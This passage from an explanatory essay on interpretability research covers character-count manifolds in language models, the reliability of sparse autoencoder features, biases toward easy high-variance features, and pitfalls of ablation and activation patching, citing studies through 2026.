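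Gurnee and colleagues describe the ripples as optimal. Ideally, each count would have a vector similar to those of nearby counts and unrelated to the rest, but that requires many dimensions. Keeping only the top few eigenvectors gives the best approximation in a small space, but it makes the vectors for distant counts alternate between opposed and similar. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the others, and obtained similar ripples.

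This is an efficient coding argument, but the ripples alone can't confirm it. The best approximation keeps the slow waves and discards the fast ones, as a low-dimensional word embedding does with historical years. The same curve can therefore come from either a need to distinguish counts in limited space or a simple symmetry in the data. Unlike the months, the character count isn't a word, so the model has to compute it from token lengths.

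The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's dimensions from one early layer and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random dimensions. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers then changed the count instead of removing it, by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one. In their test passage, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit within the limit of 50. Changing the count in only six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. An experimenter who shifted the activity of a whole grid module would hope to cause a similarly specific, predictable error.

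They also traced how the model uses the curve's shape. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Before the rotation, the similarity between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best matches reach nearly 1, so the head responds strongly when the line is almost full. If the model stored the count as a position on a straight line, no rotation would be possible, and comparing the count with the width would only multiply the two. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets cover the whole range.

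These experiments show that the model uses its estimate of the count, and identify some of the steps. They provide less evidence about the ten features, because the researchers altered the six-dimensional space rather than each feature separately. The features could be a convenient way to divide up a continuous curve. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped tuning in models with downloadable weights, and notes that automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting.

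The co-occurrence theory provides no comparable evidence about the month circle. Word embeddings are a comparison case, like the three-eyed frogs. They contain the circle but perform no calculations, so its usefulness in calculation can't explain why it appears there.

A language model could still use the circle. To test this, researchers could give it the prompt "Five months after November is" and move the activation for November two steps forward around the circle, to January, leaving everything else unchanged. A model that relies on the circle should then answer June instead of April. Karkada and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that language models use such waves for calendar arithmetic. If they are right, the circle in those models may be a by-product of text statistics that the models later learned to use during training.

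## Do sparse autoencoders recover a model's own features?

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder to find features like the ten that track character counts. This is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features are easy to describe, such as those that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew script. The edge detectors that algorithms learn from photographs are also easy to describe, but vision scientists still had to ask whether they reflect the cortex, the photographs or the learning rule. The features an autoencoder finds could likewise come from the language model, from its text or from the autoencoder's bias toward sparse codes.

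### More features than dimensions

The main reason for learning a dictionary is the superposition hypothesis, which proposes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature j has its own direction fⱼ, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions,

x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ,

where most of the weights aⱼ are zero at any moment. If the hypothesis is right, single neurons will often be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

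Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. When only feature 1 is active, measuring x along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. When all three are active, they cancel and x is zero. Features can therefore share dimensions only if few of them are active at once.

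Larger spaces have room for many more features. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions among them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) draws on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If K of N features are active, recovery takes roughly K ln(N/K) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For 160 active features out of 73,728, that is about 980 dimensions.

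### Sparse coding with a faster encoder

A sparse autoencoder approximates x as x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b, where the dⱼ are the learned directions and b is a constant vector. In its standard form, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

This is nearly the same objective that Olshausen and Field used for photographs.

| | Sparse coding of photographs | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Image patch I | Activation vector x from one layer |
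| Dictionary | Patterns φᵢ | Directions dⱼ |
| Coefficients | aᵢ, positive or negative | zⱼ, never negative |
| Error term | Squared error over pixels | Squared error over dimensions |
| Penalty on activity | λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ) | λ Σ zⱼ, or a limit on how many are active |
| Finding the coefficients | Repeated adjustment for each patch | One pass through an encoder |

The main difference is in the last row. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to each result and sets negative values to zero. This is fast enough for millions of activations, but no unit can suppress another that explains the same part of the input.

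The example of three features in two dimensions shows how a one-pass encoder can fail. Unit 1 should output 1 whenever feature 1 is active, whether alone or together with feature 2 or feature 3. Adding either of those features must therefore leave its output unchanged, so its weights must give zero for f₂ and f₃. But f₁ = −(f₂ + f₃), so the weights also give zero for f₁, and the output of 1 has to come from the bias. The unit then wrongly outputs 1 when only feature 2 is active. Sparse coding avoids this mistake by searching for the combination with the least total activity. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder of this kind cannot recover every combination of active features when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. An autoencoder could therefore learn the right dictionary and still identify the wrong features as active.

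### From 2022 to 2026

Researchers had applied sparse coding to word embeddings for years, and in 2021 Olshausen co-wrote a paper that applied it to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In 2022 a group at Anthropic set out the superposition hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used sparse autoencoders to recover known features from artificial data. Two 2023 papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models. By 2024 OpenAI had trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

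In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results from sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool, but the company had also developed an alternative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Sparse autoencoders are still widely used in late 2026, though researchers trust them less than they did in 2024.

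### Interpretable features from random networks

If interpretable features reflect what a network has learned, they should be rare in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time.

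To score a feature, a language model first described the text that activated it. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Among the smallest models, trained networks had a clearer advantage.

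The likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any one passage contains few of the possible words and topics. If the input is a sparse sum, x = Dz, then a layer of random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed but the sparse code z has not, so an autoencoder can still find it. Heap and colleagues showed in small simulations that this could also happen with nonlinear layers. High scores can therefore come from the data alone, much as place-like units appeared in untrained vision networks.

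However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. So trained models may still contain more than simple word detectors, even though the score can't distinguish those from learned features.

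### Random dictionaries

Another test keeps the trained language model and randomises the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations built from known features. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, with 20 active at a time on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active, recovered 43 per cent.

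This was a hard test, because the compressed sensing formula puts the number of dimensions needed at about 101, slightly more than the data had. But when every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the problem was solvable. In that same case, another design explained 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features.

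The researchers then tested autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and a frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what activates each feature. A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for one design. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

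| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The soft-frozen baseline comes closest, but its directions can be much more similar to a given feature than random ones are. A random direction has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, whereas one that stays within the limit can reach 0.6. When the limit was tightened to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the editing score was still 0.68. In statistical tests across two models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in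 20.

The dictionary therefore does learn something from training, but these benchmarks are poor at measuring how much. With 73,728 features, for instance, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### What each design can detect

The sparsity rule also affects which features an autoencoder finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each autoencoder design works best for concepts with a particular geometry. In the standard ReLU design and its JumpReLU variant, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the most strongly activated features for each input. Whether a feature is active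 therefore depends on the other features, which allows more flexible boundaries, but simple and complex inputs get the same number of active features.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points that stood for concepts. They scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well its activity picked out a cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when it used more active features than the cluster had dimensions. A new design, SpaDE, which responds to an input's distance from learned reference points, did well on both tests. But the researchers had designed it to handle clusters with these properties, and they warn that it can split a single concept into special cases.

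The month circle is a curved set of points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a dictionary can represent such a set through a few directions that span it, or through landmarks placed along it. An autoencoder could therefore represent the months with a few broad features or with twelve narrow ones, so the number of month features it finds depends on its design as well as on the model.

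### When a dictionary is unique

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, an autoencoder can recover the true features only if the problem has one best answer. Mathematicians call such a problem identifiable. Suppose the activations are X = AS, where the columns of A are the feature directions and S holds the strength of each feature, or source, for every input. For any invertible matrix B,

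AS = (AB)(B⁻¹S),

so AB and B⁻¹S fit the data equally well. Only further constraints, such as sparseness or a ban on negative activity, can make one answer better than the rest.

Dorrell and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for one kind of autoencoder to recover the sources behind its data. The autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly with activities that are never negative, while keeping squared activities and squared weights small. The condition resembles their condition for unique tuning curves, with source strengths in place of firing rates, except that the earlier one is not both necessary and sufficient. In both cases, the convex shape around the data must contain an ellipse. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the ellipse extends from the average to each source's nearer extreme along that source's axis, and it tilts in the opposite direction to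 any correlation between the sources. Overlapping directions change the ellipse, which can either prevent recovery or make it possible.

In practice, a sparse code recovers the sources only if they occur in enough different combinations. For example, every dog is an animal, so an "animal" unit can subtract a small fraction ε of the "dog" signal without going negative. This reduces activity in proportion to ε, while the penalty on the extra weights grows only in proportion to ε². The best code therefore mixes the two features, however much data there is. If dogs could occur without animals, the subtraction would sometimes make the unit's activity negative, and preventing that would add more to the total penalty than the subtraction removed.

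This setting differs greatly from a language model. It has fewer sources than dimensions, so it excludes superposition, the problem sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. It also assumes perfect reconstruction and penalises squared activity, whereas sparse autoencoders in practice make errors and use other sparsity rules. Researchers can check the condition only if they already know the sources. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that similar ideas will extend to dictionary learning, but nobody has yet proved an equivalent result for it.

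Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues are more optimistic about superposition in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They argue that well-trained networks represent the world's underlying variables linearly. For example, adding a vision network's activations for an elephant and for a pink ball gives roughly its activations for a picture of both. They argue that compressed sensing can then recover these variables if they are sparse enough. But their argument assumes that the world has one true set of underlying variables and that training reaches the best possible solution.

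A practical way to check for uniqueness is to train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points and compare the features. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4 per cent of features had a unique close match in the other run. The share of matches also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Strict matches rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million.

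The features that do reappear seem to be the important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that many features in small dictionaries also appear in all the larger ones, across dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. That study used embedding models, which turn text into vectors rather than generate it. Together with the results on artificial data, these findings suggest that autoencoders recover common features fairly reliably and rare ones poorly. That is a serious limit for safety work, because the behaviours auditors most want to detect may be rare.

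### Evidence that the features belong to the model

The best evidence for sparse autoencoders comes from changing features and observing the effect on the model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared feature directions with random directions of the same strength in three language models. Pushing activations strongly along feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while pushing them along random directions did not. The models are therefore sensitive to something that the autoencoders found. But the difference may arise because activations vary more along feature directions, so a stricter control would use random directions that match this variation.

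The same experiments showed that a feature's label can misdescribe its effect. Researchers had labelled some features "AI self-disclaimer" because they were most active in text where an AI described its own limits. Amplifying them gave one model a contemplative voice and made another speak as "we". The text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to the behaviour it causes, just as a neuron's receptive field can be a poor guide to its function.

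Random dictionaries also fail at some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched symbols, including some from formal mathematics libraries, by the features they activated, giving rare features more weight. A random dictionary with the same width and nearly the same average number of active features did worse than the raw activations on every task. The comparison was not entirely fair, because about 11 per cent of the random dictionary's features were never active in a calibration sample. It is still better evidence of learning than the probing scores, because a large random dictionary did not help.

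A more basic challenge is that researchers may not need a learned dictionary to interpret models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job when the essay counted positive and negative activity separately, though the figure depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

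Neurons are more plausibly the model's own units than dictionary features are, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the neurons would change the computation. But even if the neurons were legible, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. All the layers write to a shared vector, called the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. The neurons' outputs must therefore overlap there, and researchers may still need a dictionary to separate them when interpreting that vector.

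## Does a strong internal signal matter more to what a model does?

A sparse autoencoder learns to minimise squared error, so reconstructing the strong signals in a model's activity reduces its error more than reconstructing the weak ones. Other common methods also give strong signals more weight. Principal component analysis puts high-variance signals first, and researchers often judge a model of the brain by how much of the variance in recordings it predicts. Efficient coding theories include a related assumption, that a system devotes more resources to more informative variables. To test whether strong signals matter more, researchers need a system whose tasks they know completely, such as a small network they have trained themselves.

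### Two features, learned equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to output two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, so changing any one of the four changed the answer. The other 27 inputs were noise. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new lists.

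In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then predicted the activity of the last hidden layer from each feature in turn. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. Most units responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

The layer carries the same amount of information about both features. Each is present half the time, so each has 1 bit of entropy, and the layer conveys both bits without error. Variance depends on the distance between the "yes" and "no" patterns of activity. A tenfold difference in variance means that the easy feature's patterns are about 3.2 times as far apart. Without noise, the output weights can separate close patterns as reliably as distant ones. In a brain, noise blurs close patterns together, so variance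 is a better guide to information, but only when compared with the amount of noise.

### Why the easy feature dominates

Part of the reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy even before training. Its variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features but didn't close it.

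The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. A simpler example of such a feature is whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. An "either–both" network has one unit for "at least one is on" and one for "both are on", and subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's. An "only-one" network has one unit for "only X" and one for "only Y", and adds their activities.

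| X, Y | Exactly one on? | Either–both units | Only-one units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | No | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If all four input combinations are equally common, the correct answer explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units, even though the units are there only to compute that answer. By contrast, the value of a single input explains all the variance of a unit that copies it. The two networks also discard different information, since the either–both units respond identically to X alone and Y alone, while the only-one units respond identically to neither and both.

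Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated their regression with all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs, which can account for any way of combining them. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features at once. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases it reversed slightly in favor of the hard feature.

How much variance a feature explains also depends on other details of training. Features present in 10 per cent of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to explain more. Some networks reversed the usual bias. For example, one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it had learned colour first. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias with a single adjustment.

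### How common analyses go wrong

In a plot of the first two principal components, the network's activity formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task moved the hard one into even later components.

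Regression between networks can also mislead. In the table, the activity of one pair of units predicts only a third of the variance in the other pair, although both networks always give the same answer. This matters for brain research because neuroscientists often use one person's brain activity to predict another's, and treat the result as the best score a model could achieve. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the unpredicted remainder may include important computations that the two brains carry out differently. A model could then reach that score without performing those computations.

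Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by measuring the distance between each network's responses to every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. In the either–both network, the responses to X alone and Y alone are identical, and the responses to neither and to both differ the most. The only-one network swaps these two pairs. The correlation between the two networks' squared distances is −1, the lowest possible.

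Trained networks gave similarly misleading results. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. Yet the activity of the easy-task networks did not solve the hard tasks.

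A stricter definition of similarity avoids part of this problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two representations are similar in what they preserve about the whole input, they are also similar for any task derived from that input. The reverse is not true, because networks that perform the same task can discard different irrelevant details.

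### Computing with encrypted activity

A system's activity can even look unrelated to what it is computing. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them.

A simple scheme that handles only addition shows the idea. To encrypt a number from 0 to 99, add a random secret number and keep the last two digits. With secret numbers 57 and 91, 20 becomes 77 and 30 becomes 21. A computer can add 77 and 21 to get 98 without handling the original numbers. Someone who knows the secret numbers can add them to get 148, then subtract the last two digits, 48, from 98 to get the correct answer, 50. If new secret numbers are drawn each time, every encrypted value is equally likely whatever the original number, so a tuning curve plotted from those values would be flat.

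Fully homomorphic encryption can carry out any calculation built from addition and multiplication on encrypted data. Decrypting the result of any step gives the same value the ordinary calculation would have produced at that step.

The example proves only that such a system is possible. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. A system that acts on its answers would also have to decrypt them eventually, so its last stages should be easier to read.

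### What ties activity to the task

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out which constraints make a network's activity reflect its task. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The hidden activity is W₁x. The next set of weights can undo any invertible change to this activity, as with a learned dictionary. Such a change can stretch the activity, which a rotation cannot do, so it can alter the variance of each signal and the similarities between inputs.

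Suppose two hidden units carry independent signals with a variance of 1, and each has an output weight of 1. Each unit accounts for half of their total variance. If the first unit's input weights are 10 times larger and its output weight 10 times smaller, the output stays the same, but that unit now accounts for 99 per cent of the total variance.

Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while it still performed its task perfectly. They also arranged the activity of a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, so that its activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on the training images.

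Performing well on new data does not remove this freedom, and neither does resisting noise in the input, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Resisting noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error rises in proportion to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the inputs. The sum adds the squared hidden activity to the squared output weights. In the example, stretching the first unit raises its contribution from 2 to 100.01, taking the average squared activity. All the networks that minimise the sum have the same similarities between inputs, and the task's training data determine them. Penalising both sets of weights also fixes the similarities, though not always at the same values.

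Given these results, efficient coding can help connect activity to function. Dorrell and colleagues used the same two costs to explain when a signal should be split between ON and OFF cells. In a linear network, such costs can make a signal's variance a fair measure of its importance. Suppose a pathway multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, for a total effect of s. The sum w₁² + w₂² is smallest when both weights equal √s. If the input has a variance of 1, the hidden signal has a variance of s, so a pathway with four times the effect has four times the variance.

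But this relationship does not fully carry over to nonlinear networks. Lampinen and colleagues report that the biases they found generally persisted with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

### What interventions add

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the network used the signals they had found. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activity patterns for "present" and "absent", then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Changing activity along the easy feature's direction could reverse every answer about that feature without altering any answer about the hard one. The hard feature's direction worked the same way unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change because its two patterns were closer together.

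This supports Lampinen and colleagues' argument that studying representations is not hopeless. The bias towards easy features limits how complete an explanation can be, but the features that are easy to find do affect behaviour. The two-task network resembles the easy-task networks because they share a computation. Strong signals can also influence later learning. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activity, and both features were highly and equally predictive of the correct label, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

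Interventions do not remove the bias, however, because researchers often choose what to change by first looking for strong signals. They may never test a weak but necessary feature. A large change to one feature can also override others that normally contribute, making that feature look like the only cause.

### Why removing a component may change little

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains a weakness of ablation with a standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If just one of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so testing one thrower at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

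GPT-2 small, an early language model, shows a related problem when it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that three attention heads normally help the model choose "Mary". Removing all three changes its preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A backup head that is inactive in the intact model can look irrelevant to the task.

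Compensation also occurs in larger models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost support for the model's preferred answer. The team had trained the model without dropout, which randomly silences units during training, so compensation can develop without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate, imperfectly, for the loss of individual attention heads.

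Some of this apparent repair may come from components that were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They varied the strength λ of an important signal and measured how much a later component contributed to the correct answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component has only stopped opposing the signal, although it appears to be compensating for the loss. Of 81 later components, 68 responded to the signal in this way, and 52 of those had a negative γ. The researchers chose components with recognisable links to words about truth and tested only one task, so the proportions may not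 hold elsewhere.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero does not necessarily remove its signal. Suppose its activity is 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so the neutral value is 3. Setting it to zero during a false statement puts it three times as far from neutral as usual, which strengthens the "false" signal. During a true statement, the same change reverses the signal and triples its strength.

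Experiments are more informative when they remove components in combination. Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the three main heads were gone. This method identified the backup heads with a score of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. However, it requires researchers to know the main heads already. Mueller also recommends activating components when they are normally inactive, to see whether they can produce the behaviour by themselves.

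### Why a large effect can mislead

Activation patching copies part of a model's activity from one input into its processing of another. Some methods learn which direction in that activity to copy. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that copying a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state. For movie reviews in one small model, copying a single direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of copying that whole state.

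They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. Training that rewards larger effects favours directions like this one, whose effects exceed that of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. So a larger effect alone is not better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

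Patching can also create activity the model never produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activity that always lies within a circle of radius 1. Patching the vertical position of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it could activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and the output could then change as predicted for the wrong reason.

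*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this in a toy network. One unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Another unit is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning it normally stays constant. Patching a direction that combines the two uses the variation in the disconnected unit to move the dormant one, which changes the output. To check whether a dormant pathway explains an effect, researchers can remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch again. If the effect stays about the same, that explanation is less likely.
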